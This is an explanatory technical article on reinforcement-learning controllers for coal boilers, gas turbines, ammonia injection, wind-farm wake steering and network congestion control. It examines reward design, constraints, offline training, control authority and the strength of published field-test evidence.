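# Reinforcement-learning controllers in power generation and packet networks: objectives, failure modes and oversight

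## Control loops, reinforcement learning and the two kinds of facility

Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a controller by trial and reward instead of by hand design. An engineer specifies what the controller may observe, what it may change, and a number, the reward, that scores each result. A training program then searches for the rule that earns the most reward over time. The result is a learned controller, meaning one whose rule for choosing actions came from training on data or simulation. Researchers have proposed such controllers for boilers, gas turbines, wind farms and nuclear reactors, and for setting sending rates and routes in packet networks, which carry data in small, separately addressed units. The evidence comes from simulations, laboratories, short field trials and, in some cases, routine service, and a good result in one setting does not guarantee the same result in another.

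Power plants and packet networks are physically very different, but both use many feedback loops arranged in layers, and a learned controller has to fit among them.

### Two feedback loops

A feedback loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target, adjusts something that moves the quantity, and measures again. In a coal boiler, one such loop holds the oxygen left in the flue gas at a set-point, a target value that a lower-level controller tracks. Too little air leaves fuel unburnt and produces carbon monoxide, while too much carries heat up the chimney and tends to form more nitrogen oxides. Suppose the set-point is 3 per cent and the gas analyser reads 2.4. The controller opens the air dampers a little, more air reaches the burners, and after some seconds the reading climbs. This delay makes the oxygen level difficult to control, because a controller that keeps opening the dampers until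 the reading moves will have opened them too far.

A sender on a packet network runs a similar loop with less information. It observes only which acknowledgements arrive and the round-trip time (RTT) from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement, not the links or queues along the path. Congestion control is the rule that sets how fast the sender puts packets on the shared path. It usually limits the window, the number of packets sent but not yet acknowledged. With a window of 100 packets of 1,500 bytes and an RTT of 50 milliseconds, the sender transmits 24 megabits per second. If the narrowest link carries only 20, a queue builds in front of it until the RTT reaches 60 milliseconds and the same window yields 20 megabits per second. If the router has no room for the roughly 17 waiting packets, it drops some of them.

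Under TCP, the internet's long-standing protocol for reliable delivery, a sender slows down after such a loss. The design assumes that all the other senders slow down too, according to UBC Wiki's *Network Agent*, a university course page. The senders' combined rate then settles within the capacity of the most congested link. The boiler loop doesn't need this assumption because only one controller operates the dampers.

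### Conventional controllers

Most loops in a power plant use PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). With e for the gap between set-point and measurement, the controller's output is

u = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt

The proportional term responds to the current gap. The integral term adds up past gaps, so even a small persistent gap eventually forces a correction. The derivative term damps the response when the gap is closing fast. An engineer tunes the three constants and can roughly predict from them how the loop will behave.

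A PID loop handles one measurement and one actuator, and it has no model of what comes next. Model predictive control (MPC) handles many of both and looks ahead. Energy Systems Catapult's *Prospects for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide for the energy sector, defines MPC as an iterative technique that minimises a cost function over future states within a horizon. The controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict, for example, the next thirty minutes under many possible sequences of moves. It then selects the sequence with the lowest cost-function value that stays within the constraints, which are limits the controller is meant to respect however much they raise that value. It makes only the first move, then repeats the process with fresh measurements.

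For TCP senders the two best-known conventional rules are Cubic and BBR. Cubic, the default in Linux, treats a lost packet as the sign of congestion. It cuts the window to 70 per cent of its size at the loss, W_max, and then lets it grow with the time t since the loss:

W(t) = W_max + 0.4·(t − T)³

where T is the time, in seconds, at which the window regains its old size. For a W_max of 100 packets, T is about 4.2 seconds. The window climbs steeply from 70, levels off near 100, and then grows faster and faster until the next loss. BBR, which Google engineers published in 2016, does not wait for a loss. It estimates the capacity of the narrowest link from the highest recent delivery rate, and the delay of the empty path from the lowest recent RTT, and it aims to keep roughly the product of the two in flight. On the path above that is 20 megabits per second times 50 milliseconds, or about 83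 packets, which fills the link and leaves the queue nearly empty.

### State, action, reward and return

DeepMind (2016), Google's AI laboratory, describes RL as learning by trial and error "solely from rewards or punishments". Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual notation: s for the state or observation, a for the action, r for the reward, π for the policy and γ for the discount factor. At each time step the controller receives an observation, such as oxygen, steam temperature and load. The policy, the function that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes, returns an action, such as a change in damper position. The plant moves to a new state and a reward arrives. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected return, which is the discounted sum of all later rewards:

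G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

The discount factor, γ, lies between zero and one. Piot, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021), in a patent application on ways of computing the return, note that a higher value gives a longer time horizon. With one step a minute, a γ of 0.99 gives a reward an hour further off about 55 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. A γ of 0.9 gives it 0.2 per cent, so slag that builds up on boiler tubes over an afternoon has almost no influence on training.

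The reward is a single number, so everything the engineer cares about has to be included in it or set as a separate constraint. If a limit appears in the reward only as a penalty, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh that penalty, so the limit is not a constraint in the sense above.

Many training methods estimate a Q-value, the return to expect from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. After each step, the program moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It can learn only about actions the controller tries, so the controller must sometimes try actions that currently look poor. One method, which Piot and colleagues include, is to take the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. A controller that acts once a minute with an ε of 1 per cent would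 take about 14 random actions a day.

### A power facility in the patent filings

Patent applications for general RL methods often list settings in which the method might work, which makes terms like observation, action and reward more concrete. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2025), a United States application for a method in which one neural network sets goals and another acts on them, lists a power generation facility such as a solar or wind farm. The observations are voltage, current, power, temperature, fluid flow, the electrical condition of the grid, and forecasts of wind or sunlight. The actions change the mechanical or electrical configuration of a wind turbine, solar panel or rotating generator, or the voltage, current, frequency or phase of the electricity generated. The rewards relate to the power transferred to the grid, the electrical mismatch between facility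 and grid, or the energy lost inside the facility, but not to emissions or equipment wear.

The application's examples range from robots to drug design, but none is a packet network. The closest is a telecommunications data centre, where the task is to limit electricity or water use rather than to move packets.

A listing in a patent is not evidence of use. Hansen (2024), in *Learning Diverse Skills for Tasks Using Sequential Latent Variables for Environment Dynamics*, describes a different method, which makes a controller explore more widely, but his patent application contains a nearly identical passage on power generation. The passage looks like stock wording meant to keep the claims broad. Filings devoted to energy call for the same caution. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning and Consensus Control of Energy Systems* (2022) covers wind turbines that exchange data to determine a yaw angle,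 the direction in which the rotor faces. The European Patent Office published the patent in 2024, but its examiners judge whether an invention is new and inventive, not whether any wind farm uses it. A company's stated intention is not evidence of use either. Google named power plant conversion efficiency as a possible application of the machine-learning system it had built for cooling data centres.

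### Where the training experience comes from

A training program needs many examples of actions and their consequences, which can come from a simulator, the live system or old records.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning at Scale* argues for training in a simulator because it causes no wear or damage to real equipment and can cover situations that are rare or too dangerous to create on purpose. But the resulting policy fits the simulator, including its errors. When the real plant differs from the simulator, the controller faces distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use.

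Training on the live system avoids the simulator's errors but exposes the facility to the controller's exploratory actions. A badly chosen sending rate may briefly delay traffic on one network path, but few boiler operators would have reason to accept fourteen random damper movements a day.

Offline RL trains a policy from recorded operating data, with no experiments on the live system. The records cover only what the operators and existing controllers did. If nobody ever ran the boiler at 1.5 per cent oxygen, the program has no outcome for that setting but may still extrapolate a high value for it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning at Scale* counters this by training a separate part of the network to imitate the recorded actions and including a penalty in the training objective when the policy diverges from that imitation. A heavier penalty keeps the policy closer to past practice but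 leaves it less room to improve on it.

Engineers can combine these routes. Energy Systems Catapult mentions historical logs, a digital twin (a simulation of a particular installation) and transfer learning, in which the controller first trains in another environment. Hansen includes the option of continuing to train the controller after it enters service, in which case the policy running after a month is no longer the one the engineers tested.

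### Learned policies and learned models

A learned policy outputs the action itself. Other controllers use machine learning only for prediction. A trained model estimates, for example, efficiency and nitrogen oxide emissions for any combination of damper positions, and an ordinary optimiser searches for the best combination. MPC with a learned model works this way. The RL literature counts some of these arrangements as "model-based RL", so the label does not show which kind of controller a plant has.

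The distinction matters to anyone who has to approve the system. Engineers can compare a model's predictions with measurements before anybody acts on them, and they can change the objective or add a constraint without retraining the model. With a policy, they can inspect only its actions, and a new objective generally means retraining. However, the optimiser looks for the settings with the best predicted result, and some of those will be settings where the model overestimates the result.

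### The layers of a plant and of a network

The table gives the usual layers with rough time scales. Individual installations vary a good deal.

| Facility | Layer | What it sets | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Equipment loops | Positions of valves, dampers and pumps | Under a second to a minute |
| Power plant | Supervisory control | Set-points for the equipment loops | Minutes |
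| Power plant | Protection system | Shutdown or disconnection | Milliseconds to seconds, once a limit is passed |
| Packet network | End hosts | Sending rates | About one RTT |
| Packet network | Routers | Next link for each packet; which packets wait or drop | Microseconds per packet; seconds to update routes |
| Packet network | Central traffic management | Paths and shares of capacity across one operator's network | Minutes |

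In the boiler, the equipment loop holds oxygen at 3 per cent, and supervisory control determines whether 3 per cent is right for the present load and coal. A separate protection system shuts down or disconnects a machine when it passes a hard limit. It cuts off the fuel if the flame goes out and closes the steam valves if the turbine runs too fast. It has its own sensors and logic so that a fault in the ordinary controllers does not disable it.

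Shafi, Velswamy and colleagues designed learned controllers at two levels for a vessel that separates bitumen from oil-sand ore. The lower level adjusts a flow to hold the boundary between two layers of material at a set-point, and the upper level moves that set-point to recover more bitumen. Another controller regulates the density of the waste to stop sand from building up. All of these controllers learned by interacting with a detailed model of the vessel, so the results come from simulation.

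A packet network has no close counterpart to the protection system. The nearest thing at a TCP sender is the retransmission timeout, which cuts the window to a single packet when acknowledgements stop. But the timeout is part of the same software as the congestion control, so someone who replaces that software can leave it out. Responsibility is also more divided. A plant usually has one operator, while a path across the internet may cross several operators' networks, and none of those operators controls the senders.

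### Control authority

Control authority is what the controller may do without approval. At the lowest level, it only recommends a set-point, such as one for oxygen, and an operator enters or ignores it. At the next level, it changes set-points itself, within limits that engineers have fixed, and the conventional loops carry out the change. At the highest level, it drives equipment such as a damper directly, without a conventional loop in between.

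Google, for example, gave the cooling system in its data centres more authority over time. Staff at first carried out the system's recommendations by hand, and Google reported a 40 per cent cut in the energy used for cooling. DeepMind (2018) then described a version that controlled the cooling directly, with eight safety mechanisms, one of which estimates the uncertainty of each potential action.

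An operator cannot always choose freely how much authority to give a controller. If routes change every few minutes, an engineer has time to review a proposed change before it takes effect. But a sender with a round-trip time of 50 milliseconds may adjust its rate twenty times a second, too often for anyone to approve each adjustment, so a learned congestion controller has direct authority from the moment someone switches it on.

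## Combustion plants: controlling coal boilers and gas turbines

A coal boiler responds slowly enough for an operator to read a controller's advice and decide whether to follow it. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the best-documented learned controllers in power generation, which recommends combustion settings to operators. JD Technology, an arm of the Chinese retailer JD.com, built the system. Most modern coal units already reach a combustion efficiency of 90 to 94 per cent, which leaves little room for improvement, but small gains still matter because the units are large. The paper estimates that an improvement of half a percentage point on a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

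### DeepThermal's data and simulator

Mills grind the coal to powder. Fans blow the powder and air into the furnace through 20 to 48 openings, and the valve at each opening has to be set so that a large fireball forms in the centre. The heat produces steam for the turbine. DeepThermal takes readings from more than 800 sensors across these stages and covers about 100 control variables. The developers merged sensors that measure much the same thing and valves that move together, which left 100 to 170 numbers for the state and 30 to 50 for the action, depending on the plant. They collected one to two million records from one to two years of operation, with a record every 20 to 30 seconds. They left out older data because equipment changes and wears.

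DeepThermal uses offline RL. Its developers first trained a simulator on the operating records so that the controller could explore beyond what operators had done. The simulator is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from earlier time steps forward to later ones. Its structure follows the plant: it predicts the state of the mills, uses that to predict the state of the furnace, and uses both to predict the state of the steam circuit. In training, it used 20 past records to predict the next ten, or roughly three to five minutes.

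Zhan and colleagues compared the simulator with four other forecasting methods and found that it had the smallest errors. They report a root-mean-square error of 0.00065, against 0.0017 for a standard recurrent network. These figures can't be quite right, because they also report a mean absolute error of 0.0016 for the simulator, and a root-mean-square error is never smaller than the mean absolute error on the same predictions. The reported values are probably mean squared errors. If so, the ranking would not change, but the simulator's root-mean-square error would be about 0.026. In any case, accuracy on recorded data is weak evidence about settings that no operator ever tried.

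### The constrained problem

The reward at each step is

r = 0.8 × efficiency + 0.2 × reduction in nitrogen oxides

The developers chose 0.8 because efficiency is the main concern at many plants. They handle the limits separately. Each limit, for example on load, furnace pressure or temperature, has a cost that becomes positive when the boiler breaks it, and experts set the weights that combine these costs into one number. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

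maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ l

where R is the expected discounted sum of rewards, C is the expected discounted sum of combined costs, and l is the threshold. C is an average, so it can stay below l even while the boiler briefly breaks one of the limits.

To solve this problem, the training program puts a price, λ, on the cost. This price is a Lagrange multiplier, and the program uses it to form a single quantity:

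L = Q_r − λ·(Q_c − l)

Q_r is the estimated return and Q_c the estimated future cost. The program holds λ fixed while it adjusts the policy to raise L. Then it holds the policy fixed and updates the price with step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(Q_c − l))

Suppose the cost limit l is 10, the step size η is 0.01 and the current policy has an expected cost of 12. The penalty weight λ rises by 0.02, so the next round of training penalizes high-cost actions more heavily. If the expected cost then falls to 9, λ drops by 0.01. The main advantage over a fixed penalty in the reward is that nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance. But λ is used only in training. In the control room, the policy turns sensor readings into recommended settings, and no further step compares their expected cost with l.

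Estimates of return tend to drift upwards in this kind of training, so the program keeps two versions of Q_r and uses the lower one. It keeps only one version of Q_c, because taking the lower of two cost estimates would make risky actions look safer.

### Filtering the simulated data

The program trains on a mixture of real records and simulated steps. Each simulated step starts from a real record, the policy chooses an action, and the simulator predicts the outcome. Some of these predictions will be wrong, so the program applies two filters.

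One filter tests how stable the simulator's prediction is. The program adds small random disturbances to the same state and action several times and measures how widely the outputs scatter. It discards the step if the scatter exceeds a chosen percentile of the same measure across the real records.

The other filter concerns how common the situation is in the data. A second neural network estimates a density, p, for each combination of state and action. Where p is above a threshold l_p, the simulated step keeps its full reward. Below it, the program reduces the reward:

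r ← r / (1 + κ·(l_p − p))

With κ at 5, the value in the paper's benchmark tests, a combination 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward. Rare combinations therefore stay in the training data with a reduced reward. The developers keep them because they want the policy to go beyond the operators' habits where the simulator seems dependable. However, the formula changes only the reward. The program still learns from the simulator's unadjusted cost predictions, including any that are too low, in the region where the simulator had the least training data.

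The developers tested the algorithm on six standard data sets from simulated walking and running robots, and it ranked first on two and second on three. In a separate test on one of these robots, it kept the total cost below each of three limits. When they varied the filters' thresholds, a lenient sensitivity threshold worked better with a good simulator and a strict one with a poor simulator. This threshold is hard to choose for a boiler, because the records cannot be used to fully assess how good the simulator is in conditions they don't cover.

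### The field tests

In the plant tests, an operator read the recommended settings from a screen and adjusted the boiler by hand. Zhan and colleagues give results for two power stations. They report the largest rise in efficiency from the start of the test, which was reached in about an hour.

| Power station | Load | Length of test | Largest rise in efficiency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
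| Nanning | 270 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 63 minutes | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 79 minutes | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 125 minutes | 0.51 |

At Nanning, nitrogen oxides stayed roughly the same, while unburnt carbon in the ash, oxygen in the flue gas and exhaust temperature all fell. In the 200-megawatt test at Langfang, nitrogen oxides fell from about 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic metre and the exhaust cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 °C.

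These tests compared the boiler before and after the recommendations, with no similar boiler running without them at the same time. They show that operators could follow the advice for an hour or two, and that the boiler's performance improved while they did. The size of the efficiency gain is plausible, because by a common rule of thumb, lowering the exhaust temperature by 20 °C raises efficiency by about one percentage point. The 8.6 °C fall would therefore account for much of the 0.65-point gain. But the temperature fall doesn't independently confirm the gain, since plants usually calculate boiler efficiency from exhaust temperature, oxygen and unburnt carbon.

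The tests cannot show how much of the change the recommendations caused. Coal quality may shift within an hour, routine cleaning of the boiler tubes lowers the exhaust temperature, and operators who know about the test may watch the boiler more closely. The measure also exaggerates the gain, because efficiency fluctuates and its highest value over an hour will nearly always exceed its first, even if the recommendations are useless. Six rises out of six are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. An hour is also too short for slag to build up, and far too short to show reliability. A stronger test would switch the recommendations on and off in random order over several weeks, at matched loads, and compare the averages.

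The paper states that DeepThermal was "successfully deployed in four large coal-fired thermal power plants in China". The other two are Shanxi Xingneng and Huadian Xinzhou Guangyu, where the developers say they also ran tests and that industry experts approved the projects. These deployments show that the software can work with live data from different plants and that customers accepted it, but not how often operators follow its advice, how much coal a plant saves over a year, or whether all four plants still use it. The learned policy only recommends settings. The screen marks a setting in red or yellow when it is far from the recommended value, and a person decides what to do. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists DeepThermal as a real-world deployment, based on the same three Nanning figures.

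The developers also designed the system to be retrained every few months on new data so that it keeps up with wear. The July 2020 results from Langfang therefore apply only to the policy in use at the time.

### Later work at Chinese plants

More recent publications cover more applications but add little of the missing long-term evidence. Zhan's later work includes a 2025 conference paper on data-centre cooling, which *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) cites alongside DeepThermal.

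In *基于深度强化学习的火电机组制粉系统自启停智能决策*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) at the Xi'an Thermal Power Research Institute gave an RL controller more authority over a narrower task, deciding when coal mills should start and stop. Starting a mill too early wastes electricity, and starting it too late leaves the unit unable to follow its load schedule, so they evaluated both energy use and load tracking. The controller takes the grid operator's planned load as an input and acts in a closed loop, without waiting for an operator to carry out each decision. They tested it in simulation and then used it on a 1,000-megawatt unit. They describe the energy saving as significant in the abstract but give no figure there.

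*A synergetic control framework for pulverizing systems of coal-fired power plants* (2026) also deals with the mills, combining RL with dynamic matrix control, a form of MPC, to help the plant change its output more flexibly. For the furnace, Liu, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Research and Application of Intelligent Combustion Optimization Control Technology*, describe closed-loop control that uses a machine-learned combustion model to search for the best settings. Because the system has no learned policy, it isn't evidence of how such policies perform. Pu, Wu and colleagues, in *A Data-driven Multi-Step Temporal Difference Pretraining Framework of Deep Q-Network*, attribute part of the hesitation over RL in boilers to expensive exploration and slow early learning. They train the controller on historical data before it starts work.

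### Gas turbines: emissions against vibration

In a gas turbine, nitrogen oxides form mainly in the hottest parts of the flame. Modern turbines mix fuel with plenty of air before burning it, which avoids hot spots but makes the flame less stable. A small pressure wave changes the rate of burning, which in turn alters the pressure, and at some settings the two effects reinforce each other. The resulting pressure fluctuations, called combustion dynamics, shake the hardware and can eventually crack it.

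The usual remedy is a pilot flame, which burns less thoroughly mixed fuel and steadies the main flame. *Autonomous Tuning and Firing Temperature Control for Variable Engine Operating Conditions* (2018), an abstract on a Siemens system, explains that the pilot flame must be as small as possible to keep emissions low. Reducing its share of the fuel cuts nitrogen oxides but risks more vibration. The best split changes with the weather, the fuel and the turbine's age, so specialists traditionally retune the turbine from season to season.

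Siemens wanted a learned controller to tune gas turbines continuously, but the RL methods of the time needed far too much data. Siemens (2017) quotes Steffen Udluft, one of the inventors, as saying that a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to supply enough. He and Volkmar Sterzing developed a method that learns a policy from a much smaller set of recorded operating data. Siemens first called the system GT-ACO and piloted it on large turbines in the United States and South Korea. Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* describes the current product, which supplements the conventional controls. It adjusts the fuel distribution and outlet temperature control itself, so it has more authority than DeepThermal. According to the abstract, it aims to lower emissions while keeping combustion dynamics "within targeted limits", but the company's descriptions don't include the reward formula.

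All the performance figures come from Siemens. The most striking is in idw's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a Siemens press release. An expert first set a turbine by hand for minimum nitrogen oxides, then the learned controller took over, and two minutes later emissions had fallen by a further 20 per cent. The comparison has some merit because the starting point was demanding and neither weather nor fuel is likely to change much in two minutes. But the release gives no figure for vibration, although it states that lower emissions usually come with stronger oscillations and more wear, so it is unclear whether the controller found a better compromise or accepted more vibration in return for lower emissions.

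The best-known installation is at Jebel Ali M, a power station in Dubai. In Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*, a Siemens Energy executive claims up to 3.5 megawatts of extra output from each of five turbines (the 2024 review of safe RL counts four) and up to 10 per cent less nitrogen oxides. The installation has two modules, and only one uses RL. The extra megawatts probably come from the other, which uses a physical model to calculate the gas temperature at the turbine inlet, where no sensor can survive, and then compensates for the power that the turbine has lost with age. The RL module handles emissions and stability, so the 10 per cent reduction is the claim relevant to a learned policy. The article does not describe how this maximum was measured.

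### GE's learned turbine model

According to GE Digital's 2022 announcement, its Autonomous Tuning software addresses the same problem by using a machine-learning model of the turbine to find the best flame temperatures and fuel splits. The software sends adjustments to the controls every two seconds. GE does not describe it as RL. By that description, it is a learned model with an optimiser, in the terms of the previous section, whereas Siemens uses a learned policy.

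The software keeps updating this model, so checking the model's accuracy once, before it enters service, is not enough. GE Vernova's webinar *Reduce Acoustics, Emissions, and Fuel Spend with Automated Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Tuning* describes three modes. In learning mode, the software monitors how the turbine runs. When conditions have varied enough, it enters building mode and updates its model "without any human intervention". In control mode, it uses the new model to send adjustments. GE says that it monitors the process, especially in the early phases, but customers can cut the connection needed for this monitoring.

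GE Digital claims reductions of 14 per cent in carbon monoxide, 0.5 to 1 per cent in fuel use, and 10 to 14 per cent in "nitrous oxide", by which it presumably means nitrogen oxides. GE Vernova's *Gas Turbine Performance Software* adds customer cases, including a plant that runs at times of peak demand, where manual tunings fell from four to none and episodes of strong vibration fell from six in the previous year to none. Unlike the Siemens release, GE's figures cover both sides of the trade-off between emissions and vibration. However, the plant's before-and-after figures compare periods with different weather and possibly a different running pattern.

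The webinar also presents a test in which GE turned the tuner off and on again at one site. This design is better than a single before-and-after comparison because engineers can repeat it under similar conditions, but here the plant's load differed with the tuner on and off. The presenter explains that emissions had been restricting the plant's output and that the tuner removed the restriction. That may well be a real benefit, but emissions vary with load, so the chart doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning.

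GE also claims that the software cannot harm the turbine, because every command passes through the existing control system and its safety limits. Those limits can block an extreme setting, but they give less protection against a long series of allowed settings that each cause slightly more wear.

### Ammonia injection

Many plants remove nitrogen oxides after combustion as well. In selective catalytic reduction, the plant injects ammonia into the flue gas, and a catalyst helps the ammonia turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Too little ammonia leaves nitrogen oxides in the gas, while any excess passes through unreacted, which operators call ammonia slip, and this wastes money and also pollutes. The process is hard to control because its effects can lag by about 15 minutes.

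*Reinforcement Learning for Online Adaptation of Model Predictive Controllers*, by Hedrick, Reynolds and colleagues at West Virginia University and the US National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), takes a cautious approach to this problem. A model predictive controller sets the ammonia flow, and the learned policy chooses only how many steps ahead the controller predicts and how many future moves it plans. The reward is the negative of the squared gap between the nitrogen oxide level and its set-point, with no term for ammonia. Exploration is much less risky in this arrangement because the policy's random choices, made in 5 per cent of steps, affect only the controller's planning, so the ammonia valve never receives a random command. The researchers assume that all the permitted choices keep the loop stable.

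All the tests were in simulation. The researchers first trained the policy on the controller's own simplified model, then applied it to a detailed model of the catalyst unit, which they had checked against data from an industrial plant. They compared it with a standard industrial scheme in which the ammonia flow follows the incoming nitrogen oxides and a PID loop corrects the remaining error. The table gives the total squared error for each test, so lower is better.

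| Controller | Changes in gas temperature | Following a varying load |
|---|---|---|
| Standard industrial scheme | 622 | 33 |
| MPC with fixed settings | 685 | 59 |
| MPC with RL, after practice only | 462 | 38 |
| MPC with RL, first run with online learning | 453 | 40 |
| MPC with RL, after further online learning | 384 | 14 |

When the load varied, the learned policy at first did slightly worse than the standard scheme on this measure, because its training had included few small, slow changes. It overtook the standard scheme only after running on the simulated plant for some time. A real plant would perform slightly worse during that period. The standard scheme was also simpler than many industrial versions, as Hedrick and colleagues acknowledge, so the learned policy's advantage might be smaller in practice.

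The ammonia saving came from a second controller, which keeps nitrogen oxides near a limit while minimising slip. In a simulation using ordinary MPC without RL, it used 0.94 per cent less ammonia than the standard scheme, or 5.4 per cent less if nitrogen oxides could rise slightly. The paper's conclusion nevertheless calls the controller "RL-augmented", and NETL's account of the project presents both results as products of reinforcement learning.

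Conventional MPC has come closer to everyday use here. Hedrick and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which other researchers ran it on the catalyst unit of a working power plant and cut ammonia consumption by up to 25 per cent. Two members of the West Virginia group have continued to combine RL and MPC. *Continuous learning of the value function utilizing deep reinforcement learning* (Beahr, Hedrick and Bhattacharyya, 2025) uses RL to learn the objective for the predictive controller, which supplies the constraints.

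## Wind farms and nuclear reactors

Engineers can tune one gas turbine without affecting the next, but wind turbines interfere with each other because each takes energy from the wind and leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air. *WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of simulated wind farms for testing RL, cites estimates that wakes reduce the output of large offshore farms by 10 to 20 per cent. The extra turbulence also raises fatigue loads on the turbines downstream by 5 to 15 per cent.

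### Wake steering

Most farms use a greedy strategy, in which every turbine faces the wind to maximise its own output. Wake steering turns some turbines slightly away from the wind. A turned turbine produces less power, but it pushes the air sideways, so its wake can pass beside the next turbine instead of through it. Suppose three turbines stand in line with the wind, and the front one produces 2 megawatts while the two behind it produce 1 megawatt each. If turning the front turbine cuts its output by 0.2 megawatts and gives each of the others an extra 0.3, the farm's output rises from 4.0 to 4.4 megawatts, or 10 per cent. If the wind came from the side, no wake would reach another turbine, and the same turn would only reduce the farm's output.

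Engineers conventionally use a model of the wakes to calculate the best yaw angles for each wind direction, and store them in a lookup table that the farm's controller reads. Errors in the model can therefore lead to poor angles. RL is attractive because it could in principle find good angles from measured power alone, but the effect of each turn is delayed. If the turbines are 900 metres apart and the wind blows at 10 metres per second, a deflected wake takes at least 90 seconds to reach the next turbine. The wind may have changed by then, which makes it hard to tell how the turn affected power.

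### A wind tunnel test of offline RL

Su, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control*, trained a policy from recorded data and tested it on three model turbines in a wind tunnel in Milan. The reward at each step is

r = Σ P_i − k·Σ |γ_i|

where P_i is the power of turbine i, γ_i is its yaw angle relative to the wind, and k is a weight. The penalty on yaw stands in for structural load.

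The paper sets k at 0.1 and gives power in kilowatts, but these values can't fully describe the reward. A rotor 1.1 metres across can extract at most about 50 watts from the tunnel's wind of 5.35 metres per second, so a 10 per cent gain across three turbines would add at most about 0.015 kilowatts. A 20-degree turn would subtract 0.035 from the reward with the angle in radians, and far more in degrees. The developers presumably rescaled one of the terms. Without knowing the scaling, readers can't tell from k how much power the policy would give up to avoid a degree of yaw.

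Training adjusts the policy π to maximise the average, over the recorded data, of

λ_r·Q(s, π(s)) − |π(s) − a|² − λ_s·|π(s) − π(s̃)|²

The term with λ_r favours actions with a high Q-value. The next term penalises the squared gap between the policy's action and a, the action in the records, which keeps the policy close to past practice. The last term, in which s̃ is the state s with a little random noise added, penalises a policy whose commands change sharply when its measurements barely change. Su and colleagues introduced this term because the standard method produced jittery commands that slow yaw motors could not follow. They set λ_s to 0.5 and λ_r to 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so that the balance between the terms does not depend on the units of the reward.

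The turbines stood five rotor diameters apart on a turntable, which rotated to imitate changes in wind direction measured over five days at a site in northern Germany and compressed into 90 minutes. The wind speed stayed constant and the direction stayed within 15 degrees of the reference alignment, where wakes matter most. The 10 per cent gain therefore isn't an estimate of a farm's extra annual energy output, since the wind often blows from directions where steering helps little or not at all. The policy also received an accurate wind direction from the turntable's position sensor, whereas a real farm has to estimate it from instruments in turbulent air.

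The training records came from the greedy strategy and 12 lookup tables, which the researchers calculated using three wake models and four assumptions about the uncertainty in wind direction. They ran every table on the same nine ten-minute wind sequences that they later used for the test. After the first test, they added the policy's own data to the records and retrained the policy, then did so once more.

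All three versions of the policy produced about 10 per cent more power than the greedy strategy. The front turbine usually lost power, while the two behind it gained, in some wind directions by more than 100 per cent. The best version slightly outperformed both a lookup table calibrated with measured data and a policy trained by online RL, which learns by interacting with its environment, but these differences were about as large as those between the three versions. Su and colleagues acknowledge that such small differences probably wouldn't be measurable on a full-scale farm.

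Training the offline policy took about 5 per cent as long as training the online one. This is an advantage over other forms of RL, but it does not show that offline RL needs fewer resources than a lookup table. The 5 per cent figure also excludes the work of collecting the records. That meant running thirteen controllers for 90 minutes each, which corresponds to about 65 days on a full-size farm at the experiment's time scale.

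### What parity with the lookup table means

In this experiment, RL gave no measurable increase in power over the conventional method. Su and colleagues see the result as evidence that a policy can recover a nearly optimal strategy without a wake model. The training program used no wake model, but wake models had produced most of the actions in the records it learned from, including the actions of the table used for comparison, and one training term rewards imitation. The result shows that the method can extract a good strategy from a mixture of good and mediocre examples, but not that it could find one on a farm that has always faced its turbines into the wind, because those records would contain almost no variation in yaw. Su and colleagues suggest that small, deliberate yaw movements could supply the variation, but they did not train a policy on such data alone.

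Their case for RL therefore depends on flexibility. One argument is that a policy can switch sharply at wind directions where the best angle changes sign. If a lookup table lists −20 and +20 degrees for neighbouring wind directions, interpolating between them gives zero, and the steering effect disappears. Engineers could also fix this with a finer table or a rule against interpolating across the switch.

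A stronger argument for RL is that the pattern of wakes changes whenever a turbine stops for repairs. A farm with 20 turbines has more than a million possible combinations of running and stopped machines, too many to prepare a table for each. An RL policy could continue training on data from the new arrangement, but collecting that data would take time, while a fast wake model might produce a new table straight away. Su and colleagues leave a test of this adaptation to future work, and it would be more informative than another comparison on a fixed layout.

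### Learning on a running farm

Online RL does not need records from an earlier controller, but it starts by making poor decisions. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, Nilsen, Quick and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a simulated farm of four turbines, where an untrained policy produced about 12 per cent less power than the greedy strategy. Training other policies to imitate yaw angles from a wake model before online learning raised their initial output to roughly the greedy level.

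With or without this preparation, the policies gained about 4 per cent over the greedy strategy after 250,000 steps and slightly more than 6 per cent after 500,000. The paper's abstract gives the gain as about 7 per cent. Either figure is again close to the 5.96 per cent gained by a lookup table.

If each step is one command, issued every 10 seconds, 250,000 steps amount to 29 days of operation. But the simulation covered only a 30-degree range of wind directions. A real farm where the wind blew equally often from every direction would need about a year to collect the same experience. Preparation therefore matters to an operator, even though it made little difference to the final result.

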